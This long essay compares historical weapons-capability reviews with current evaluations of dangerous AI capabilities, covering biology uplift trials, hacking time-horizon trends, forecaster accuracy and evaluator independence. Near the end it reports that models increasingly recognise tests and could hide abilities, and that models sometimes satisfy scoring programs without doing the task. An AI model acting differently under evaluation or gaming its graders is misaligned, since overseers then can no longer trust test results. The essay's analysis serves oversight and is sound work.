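The Missile Defense Agency has long said that outside critics use data that is old and, because they can't see secret material, inaccurate. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022) reports this complaint and notes that the physicists' 2022 panel included several known supporters of nuclear arms control. Frederick Lamb, the panel's chair, answered that public information was up to date and sufficient for general questions of technology and policy. The agency's spokesman said that since 2017 its interceptors had hit both targets in two realistic tests, despite countermeasures. Because of secrecy, outsiders can't tell how good those countermeasures were, so they can neither confirm nor refute the agency's claim.

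The critics' one clear example is the society's 2022 report. Seven months after publishing it, the society admitted errors that had understated how well a new plan for shooting down missiles might work, according to The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022). The revised 2025 edition still reached the same general verdict.

People's political sympathies don't predict their arguments very well. The National Research Council expressed doubts about boost-phase missile defence in a 2012 report. Yet George Lewis and Theodore Postol, two long-standing critics of American missile defence, called the report "an astonishing document" full of flawed assumptions, SpaceNews reported.

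Access to secrets has a mixed record too. With it, the 1940 committee would have known about the secret jets. But Fletcher's panel had official access and was still too optimistic, and Carter, who had full access, thought it made little difference. In *APS Report Has Numerous Errors*, Frederick Seitz, who chaired the missile-defence programme's science advisers, correctly said that the physicists' 1987 study contained mistakes and called them "not small", but he was wrong to think they made the study worthless. Full access matters most when a secret result would overturn the verdict, and reviewers without access can't know whether such a result exists.

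### Do experts learn from their own reviews?

Organisations usually judge old forecasts by asking experts to look back and draw lessons. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman argue in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010) that these lessons are often wrong. They cite research in which doctors who were 80% sure of a pneumonia diagnosis were right about 18% of the time. In another study, political analysts remembered their old probabilities as 10 to 15% closer to what had happened than they were. Vague wording makes old forecasts easier to misjudge, because someone who wrote that an event "could occur" can claim success whether or not it happens.

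Their alternative is to have several readers turn each forecast's wording into a probability, and then have experts who have not seen the forecast judge whether the event happened. They tried this on ten intelligence reports with 144 forecasts that the experts could judge. Of the 34 forecasts that readers put at about 80%, 28 came true (82%), as did 7 of the 15 at about 60% (47%).

These results show that forecasts can be scored, but not that scoring makes forecasters better. They also weaken the case for scoring a little, since the intelligence forecasts turned out fairly accurate without it. The evidence that self-review fails comes from other professions, and Lehner and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the point.

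Newer studies of the method are encouraging. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very good, if anything too cautious. In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, volunteers given less than an hour of training were 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained volunteers. Researchers could detect such a small benefit only because they scored a very large number of forecasts. Most of the tournament questions were settled within about a year, but a panel reviewing a new weapon may wait 20 years to learn whether it was right.

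Lehner and colleagues cite research in which the average of people's forecasts before a meeting was more accurate than the forecast they agreed on face to face. Schwitters thought JASON's strength was that members worked together for weeks. Both could be true. Discussion can bring out something most of the group doesn't know, such as what Isaac Lubbock had learned about liquid-fuel rockets by 1943, but it can also pull people towards a shared mistake. A panel could get the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment by having its members write down private estimates before they talk and again afterwards.

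Lehner and colleagues accept that experts will misjudge some outcomes, but argue that this does little harm if the errors are random. When weapons reviews are scored this way, the cases lost to cancellation are not random, because governments are more likely to cancel programmes that reviewers disliked. This problem is less serious for most intelligence forecasts. The marks for the 21 reviews also lack the method's main safeguard, because everyone who assigned them knew both the verdict and the outcome.

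## How are dangerous AI capabilities reviewed today, and how have the verdicts fared?

Reviewers of AI models can find out whether they were right much sooner than reviewers of weapons can, sometimes within months, though by then a newer model has usually replaced the one they tested. In the short record so far, forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve at tests, but overestimated how much it would help beginners in the largest laboratory trial in biology.

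### Who reviews the models

AI companies do most of the testing themselves. When they release a new model, they publish a system card, which describes what the model can do, how they tested it and which safeguards they added. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google, have also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

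Anthropic finds it hard to say whether its models reach CB-1, so it applies the safeguards to the strongest ones as if they do. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves no verdict to check for accuracy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research, which makes verdicts from different months harder to compare.

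Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Both have depended largely on companies agreeing to give them access. Outside evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures how much work AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which helps write virology tests.

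The International AI Safety Report resembles a National Academies study. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarises published evidence for governments, but doesn't test models itself. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition described real incidents.

Outside evaluators sometimes review a company's verdict as well as its model. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It gave METR some unpublished material to check the argument, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

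By the autumn the dispute was partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In September Anthropic gave two reasons for judging that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for automated research. The model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, and AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected when Anthropic decided that its next model was also below the threshold. METR's estimate and Anthropic's test may not measure the same thing, since faster research may not speed up progress by the same amount. But an estimate that close to 2, and possibly above it, is not evidence that the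 effect of AI is safely below a doubling.

### Uplift and elicitation

Reviewers of dangerous AI capabilities often try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. If 6% of people succeed with the internet alone and 12% succeed when they also have AI, the uplift is a factor of two. The result depends on who takes part. AI may help beginners more because they know less, or help specialists more because they can tell when the AI is wrong.

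A model can also look weaker than it is because testers failed to draw out its full abilities, a task researchers call elicitation. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will fail many of these tests, so Anthropic runs some of them on a "helpful-only" version without those safeguards, though even that version occasionally refuses. Testers also have to decide how much time, computing power and software to give the model.

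An AI model's low score is weaker evidence than a failed physics experiment can be. The team that tested the hafnium claim could put an upper limit on the size of any effect, but a low score shows only how well the model did with the help it was given in the test.

### The biology trial

Early uplift studies mostly took place on paper. In January 2024 the research institute RAND reported that teams planning a fictional biological attack did about equally well with and without AI. The same month OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, and found small gains that were not statistically significant. These models were soon obsolete. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to an article for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run a later trial. Companies could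 no longer cite low scores as a sign of safety.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge would help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

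For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy. Staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

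| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the first row. The difference in the second falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The third meets it (P = 0.025), but that comparison leaves out people who stopped coming, which can bias the result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they added after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the novices' chances of success or more than doubled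 them.

The trial couldn't give a clearer answer because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they actually saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%:

0.066 ÷ 0.934 ≈ 0.07, and 0.14 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 12%

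So "no significant difference" here does not mean "no uplift". It does make a very large uplift unlikely for these people and these models.

The models did badly on the DNA task, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Beginners may not have known enough to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells, so using it more would not necessarily have helped. By contrast, in another study where novices answered biology questions on a computer, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without.

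In their trial, Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a working laboratory and tested the steps separately, so even the participants who finished did not show that they could complete a whole project. The trial also did not include experienced biologists, who are better at catching a model's mistakes. In a written exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of their plans was judged fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

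The trial was also slow. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model. That would work only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

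### Later decisions about biological weapons

Anthropic became less confident in its verdicts as its models improved. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it cut the blocks by about 85% in August because they stopped too much harmless work, but still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology.

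The September tests of Mythos 5.1 again produced high scores and more modest human ratings. On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic also asked specialists to work with the model and rate how much it helped, from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert but a third gave it 0, and with so few raters, one person's opinion can change the overall result.

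Another exercise came closer to testing the question behind CB-2, whether AI can replace scarce specialists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is probably the most worrying result in the card, though there were only five teams and none worked without AI for comparison.

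Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Mowshowitz agreed with the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. In one exercise with that model, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without it, but no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

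Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have crossed the threshold. The Lexington group's verdict on the nuclear bomber had a similar omission. Anthropic can reasonably answer that no single score shows whether a model can replace an expert. But without a number or a named task, outsiders can't tell whether a later model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's judgment that the risk is low also assumes that its safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's biology filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people, all vetted by outside companies, had access. A review of the model alone would not have found that the filters were off.

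### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they used the model to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) claimed a "striking leap" in scores on many tests.

Most outsiders could not test the model, and some doubted the claims. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and asked what part humans had played in its successes. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question, although his organisation had published a video raising the alarm.

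Britain's AI Security Institute did have access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. The institute's researchers had good evidence about what the model could do to a vulnerable network, but much less about what it could do against an opponent. As Quinn reported, they could not tell whether it could attack well-defended systems.

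In June the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a software flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. The researchers combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index. They estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

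Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen little difference between those two models. Those people had relied partly on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic released in April. Several of the older tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, so the results could not distinguish them.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised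 four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that older models had been too.

Epoch AI expected the count of serious flaws to keep rising because new discoveries take time to appear in public records. But the count does not show how many flaws were repaired or used in attacks. Epoch AI also warned that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

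Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. It is still unclear whether it was also a large advance in finding them, because nobody has published a comparison that gives old and new models the same budget.

### What forecasters expected

A 2022 tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

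| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four surprises in the same direction suggest a real bias, though one would prove little. The four are not independent, because they all resulted from the same progress in language models. Across all the questions with known outcomes, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extension of the existing trend.

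Biologists made a similar mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The study reports that o3 had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey. Progress also made JASON's 2017 verdict on general AI out of date, but more slowly.

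Forecasters erred in the other direction on the biology trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result.

| Median forecast of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
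| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would finish. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, their median forecast, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecasters may have been less wrong about the uplift from AI. Their median forecasts of 27% with AI and 12% without it imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

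Superforecasters were worse than the experts at forecasting AI test scores and better at forecasting the result of the trial. They generally expected less of AI, which made their forecasts less accurate when it did well and more accurate when it fell short. Their better forecast of the trial therefore doesn't necessarily mean they understood laboratory work better than virologists do.

Forecasters also found it hard to estimate risk from capabilities. In the earlier study, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI later matched them, but when Parry and colleagues asked another group a largely similar question, the median was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after people learned the trial's result. The groups and the wording differed, and companies had since added safeguards,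 but people may also have decided after AI passed the test that it mattered less than they had thought.

### Do reviewers underrate or overrate AI?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI has surprised experts for over a decade, and that governments and companies are therefore planning for slower progress than they will get. One of its examples is a forecasting contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% a year later, and it was 50%. People who hold this view can also argue that the biology trial measured what beginners could do with models that companies have since replaced. Both the models and the public's skill at using them have improved, so the trial may be a poor guide to the danger today. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

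The opposite view is that reviewers give test scores too much weight. A test question states the problem, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not know that anything has gone wrong. Companies can also gain publicity by announcing that their models are dangerously powerful. But they also have a reason to understate the danger, because crossing a threshold obliges them to apply expensive safeguards.

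Much of the evidence fits both views, because forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated progress that depended on physical work. The 2022 tournament shows the same split outside AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 10,000 tonnes. Kott and Perconti's forecasters were also more accurate about information technology than about physical weapons.

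Hacking needs no laboratory, so high scores on hacking tests should turn into practical ability sooner than high scores in biology do. Organisations have used Mythos Preview to find software flaws, which offers some support for this, though defenders can use the same models to repair their software. The pattern is based on one tournament and one trial, and robots or automated laboratories could weaken it by doing the physical work.

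| Verdict | Position in December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: a 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level in mathematics by July 2025 | It did | Wrong dismissal on timing |
| Most biosecurity forecasters: AI will match top virologists on a test only after 2030 | It did by April 2025 | Wrong dismissal on timing |
| Median forecaster, 2025: 27% of novices with AI will complete the biology tasks | 5.2% did | Wrong endorsement on usefulness |
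| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview is a leap in exploiting flaws | About seven months ahead of the trend | Right on engineering |
| Anthropic, April 2026: it is also a leap in finding flaws | Spending on searches rose at the same time | Open |
| Anthropic, September and November 2026: its models can't replace the specialists needed for a new biological weapon | No public test has shown otherwise | Open |

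It may be a long time before anyone knows whether the last verdict was right. No responsible reviewer would test it by letting a team build the weapon, and if no attack occurs, nobody will know whether that is because the model was too weak to help or because the safeguards worked.

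## What carries over from weapons reviews to AI, and what does not?

Most of the practices that helped weapons reviewers would also help people judge claims about dangerous AI. Several need changing, because AI improves within months and a low test score may only mean that the testers gave the model too little help. The comparison between required and demonstrated performance needs the most change, because it is of little use for AI unless reviewers also know how fast the gap is closing.

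### From a gap to a date

Suppose reviewers decide that a model would be dangerous if it could complete hacking tasks 100 times as long as today's best model can manage. If that length keeps doubling at a steady rate,

time to close the gap = log₂(gap) × doubling time

Closing a hundredfold gap takes about 6.6 doublings. That is 3.3 years if the length doubles every six months, and 2.2 years if it doubles every four. The physicists of 1987 reported gaps of this size and larger for beam weapons, but they had no steady trend they could use to estimate when those gaps would close.

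AI's hacking ability does have a measured trend, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each test task, then uses a model's results to calculate its time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model moved the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

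| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Time to close a gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Estimate of November 2025 | 4.4 years |
| 5.0 months | Top of the February 2026 range | 2.8 years |
| 4.7 months | Estimate of February 2026 | 2.6 years |
| 4.1 months | Bottom of the February 2026 range | 2.3 years |

The uncertainty is much larger than the half-year range given in February. The estimated doubling time had been eight months as recently as November, so one revision brought the date forward by almost two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. At the November rate, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours, a factor of 30, would have taken more than three years. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are not many, and AISI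 could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The rate may also be rising because AI now helps to build AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If hacking sped up by the same factor, the gap of 100 would close in about 1.3 years (range 0.9 to 2.0). This is a rough guide, since the two estimates measure different things.

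Reanalyses of METR's time horizons, which are mostly for software tasks, suggest that researchers can measure how fast AI is improving better than how capable it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 4.7 months, an error that large would shift the predicted date for reaching a given horizon by almost six months.

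The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Epoch AI checked four measures of AI progress for a recent acceleration and found none in one of them, a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Attackers don't face those limits, so the rate from that test would be the wrong one for judging an attack.

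The doublings also don't all take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1, but argues that other growth curves also fit the same data. A reviewer who extends the line for several years relies on an assumption the data can't confirm.

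The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As the tasks become too easy, the results depend more on how analysts process the data. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

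### Test tasks and real work

A larger problem is deciding where the trend starts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on test tasks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how AI performs in their own work. Naam estimates that the best models available at the start of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so the choice of starting point matters slightly more than the whole gap in the example.

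The comparison has two weaknesses. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from another index of AI ability, so it is not a METR measurement. Some of the jobs that employees give to AI may also be impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes its agents' performance as uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the answer.

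The right starting point depends on the danger, even when a panel is judging the same model. Breaking into a computer is fairly similar to a test task, because the attacker can see at once whether it worked. Running a research programme for a new biological weapon is more like office work, where the goal is less clear and mistakes can go unnoticed for weeks.

### An attacker can try again

The reviewers who wrongly dismissed jets and the V-2 had ruled out one design and then concluded that no design would work. A reviewer of AI can make the same mistake by assuming that an attacker will follow one plan and try it only once.

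Suppose an attack has five stages, and a person using an AI model has a 60% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five at the first try is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

If the attacker can try each stage three times, and the tries are independent, the chance of passing a stage rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. The chance of completing all five is then

0.936⁵ ≈ 72%

A panel would call the attack unlikely if it assumed one try and likely if it allowed three, even though the model is no better in the second case.

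Repeated tries are often not independent, though. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the stages of the attack follow this pattern, and the model succeeds 80% of the time on the mixed third. Its average is still 60%:

⅓ + (⅓ × 0.8) = 0.6

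Three tries raise the success rate on the mixed third to 99.2% but don't help with the third that always fails. The chance of passing a stage therefore rises only to 66%, and the chance of completing the attack to only 13%.

Attempts fail together when their failures have a common cause, such as a fact the model doesn't know. Missile interceptors likewise fail together when they all chase one decoy. Attempts are closer to independent when failures come from bad luck, or when the attacker switches to another method or model. To retry a stage, the attacker also has to notice that it failed and have enough time and material to repeat it. Novices in the biology trial may not have noticed when the models gave them wrong DNA sequences.

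An attacker also can't rely on repeated attempts if a failed one alerts the victim. AISI runs simulated attacks on small company networks, including one with 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed that one in 6 of 10 attempts, and a harder simulation in 3 of 10. An attacker who could retry without consequences would need only one success. But these networks had no active defenders, so failed attempts carried no penalty. AISI plans to add defences to future tests, which would help reviewers judge how useful a model would be against an opponent.

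### No known ceiling and cheap copies

Herrmannsfeldt could show that triggering hafnium with X-rays would use more energy than it released. Nobody has a similar argument that an AI model can't plan an attack, and people can already plan one, so physics evidently doesn't rule the task out. Reviewers of AI can usually accept that a capability is physically possible and spend their time on engineering, timing and usefulness.

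METR has seen no sign that the growth in time horizons is slowing, and points out that nobody can reliably estimate where such growth will level off before it starts to. But physical limits still constrain what an attacker can do with a model's help. Cells take days to grow however good the instructions are, and someone has to obtain the materials. So calculations like those weapons reviewers used can still rule out some attacks.

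AI also spreads differently from missiles. Each Atlas missile had to be built in a factory, but once a company has trained a model, it can run another copy as soon as it has a free computer, and so can anyone who steals or downloads the file. Rare successes matter more when many copies can each make an attempt. If an attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, 300 of them will produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A success rate too low for a missile defence might therefore be enough for a criminal who can try hundreds of times. Defenders can run many copies too, so the result may depend on who gets access first and how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find.

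### What test results can prove

Replication is a good way to check claims that a model can do something. If a company reports that its model broke into a test network, another team can repeat the test with the same tools. The second team needs the same version of the model, because versions sold under one name can differ, as they did for Mythos Preview.

It is harder to show that a model can't do something than that it can. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks within that limit, but solved it on every attempt without the limit. In the simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought even more would probably improve the results. If a model falls only slightly short of a danger threshold in a limited test,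 reviewers shouldn't conclude that it is safe.

Unlike lasers, AI models can recognise some tests. In November 2026 METR published work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor on 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. The work doesn't show that any model deliberately did badly on a test. But a model that can recognise a test could behave better in it than in ordinary use, or hide an ability, so reviewers need to compare test results with records of what the model does for real users.

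Scores can also be too high. A model sometimes satisfies the program that marks its answer without doing the task, and METR has people check suspicious runs before it publishes a result. A score shows the minimum a model can do only if reviewers have ruled out this kind of cheating.

### Which mistake costs more?

When reviewers wrongly endorsed a weapon that a government hoped to build, the government usually wasted money, as with the nuclear-powered bomber. Wrongly accepting a claim that an AI model is dangerous leads to unnecessary safeguards, but wrongly dismissing it could allow an attack that kills many people.

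AI reviewers also face a different pressure. Promoters of beam weapons wanted reviewers to conclude that the weapons would work, but an AI company can avoid the cost of safeguards if reviewers find its model harmless. With AI, independence would therefore matter most for keeping reviewers from wrongly dismissing a dangerous capability, rather than from wrongly endorsing one.

Suppose safeguards on a model would cost $100 million in lost work. An attack would do $10 billion of damage, and the safeguards would stop half of all such attacks. They are worth having if

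chance of an attack × 0.5 × $10 billion > $100 million

which is true whenever the chance is above 2%. A panel that put the chance at 5% should recommend the safeguards, even though it thinks an attack is unlikely. If it reported only that the model was "probably not dangerous", the people reading its verdict could easily make the wrong decision. The General Advisory Committee did better when it kept its odds for the hydrogen bomb separate from its advice.

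This reasoning can justify almost anything if reviewers imagine a large enough loss, so a panel needs evidence for both the probability and the size of the loss. It also has to count the harm that safeguards do. If blocking biology questions held up medical research at a cost of $1 billion, the chance of an attack would have to exceed 20% to justify the block. False alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning.

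It also matters whether the company can correct the mistake later. It can't once people have downloaded the model, so reviewers should ask for stronger evidence of safety before a company releases a model's files than before it offers the same model through its own computers.

### Who should review the models?

The most detailed recent proposal is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several companies had already called for outside evaluators to work inside them. The letter asks all leading AI companies to accept such evaluators on five conditions:

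1. The evaluators control what they write, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
3. The evaluators can publish their methods and findings and speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company can't punish them with lawsuits, and their funding continues if the findings are unwelcome.
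5. They get the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

JASON's disputes with the Pentagon support giving evaluators secure funding, and the British debate over the V-2 supports letting them disagree openly. The evidence from weapons reviews is more mixed on whether evaluators need inside access, but access should matter more for AI because much of the important evidence is inside the companies. Carter could assess beam weapons largely from published physics, but an outsider can't work out from published research how much faster a company's engineers work with AI.

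A recent assessment of Anthropic shows the strengths and limits of this approach. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions openly. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR reports that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. They do know that important evidence is missing, because METR had kept the right to say so.

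The forum's conditions might not have prevented this, since they let companies remove material to protect intellectual property. They would only have put a time limit on it. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will lead to any meaningful oversight. A company that can choose its evaluators and edit their reports has much the same power over them as the Pentagon had over its advisers. The AI Evaluator Forum says that embedded evaluators should add to other kinds of oversight rather than replace them. Some of its signatories also work for organisations that would do the evaluating, so they have an interest in the proposal.

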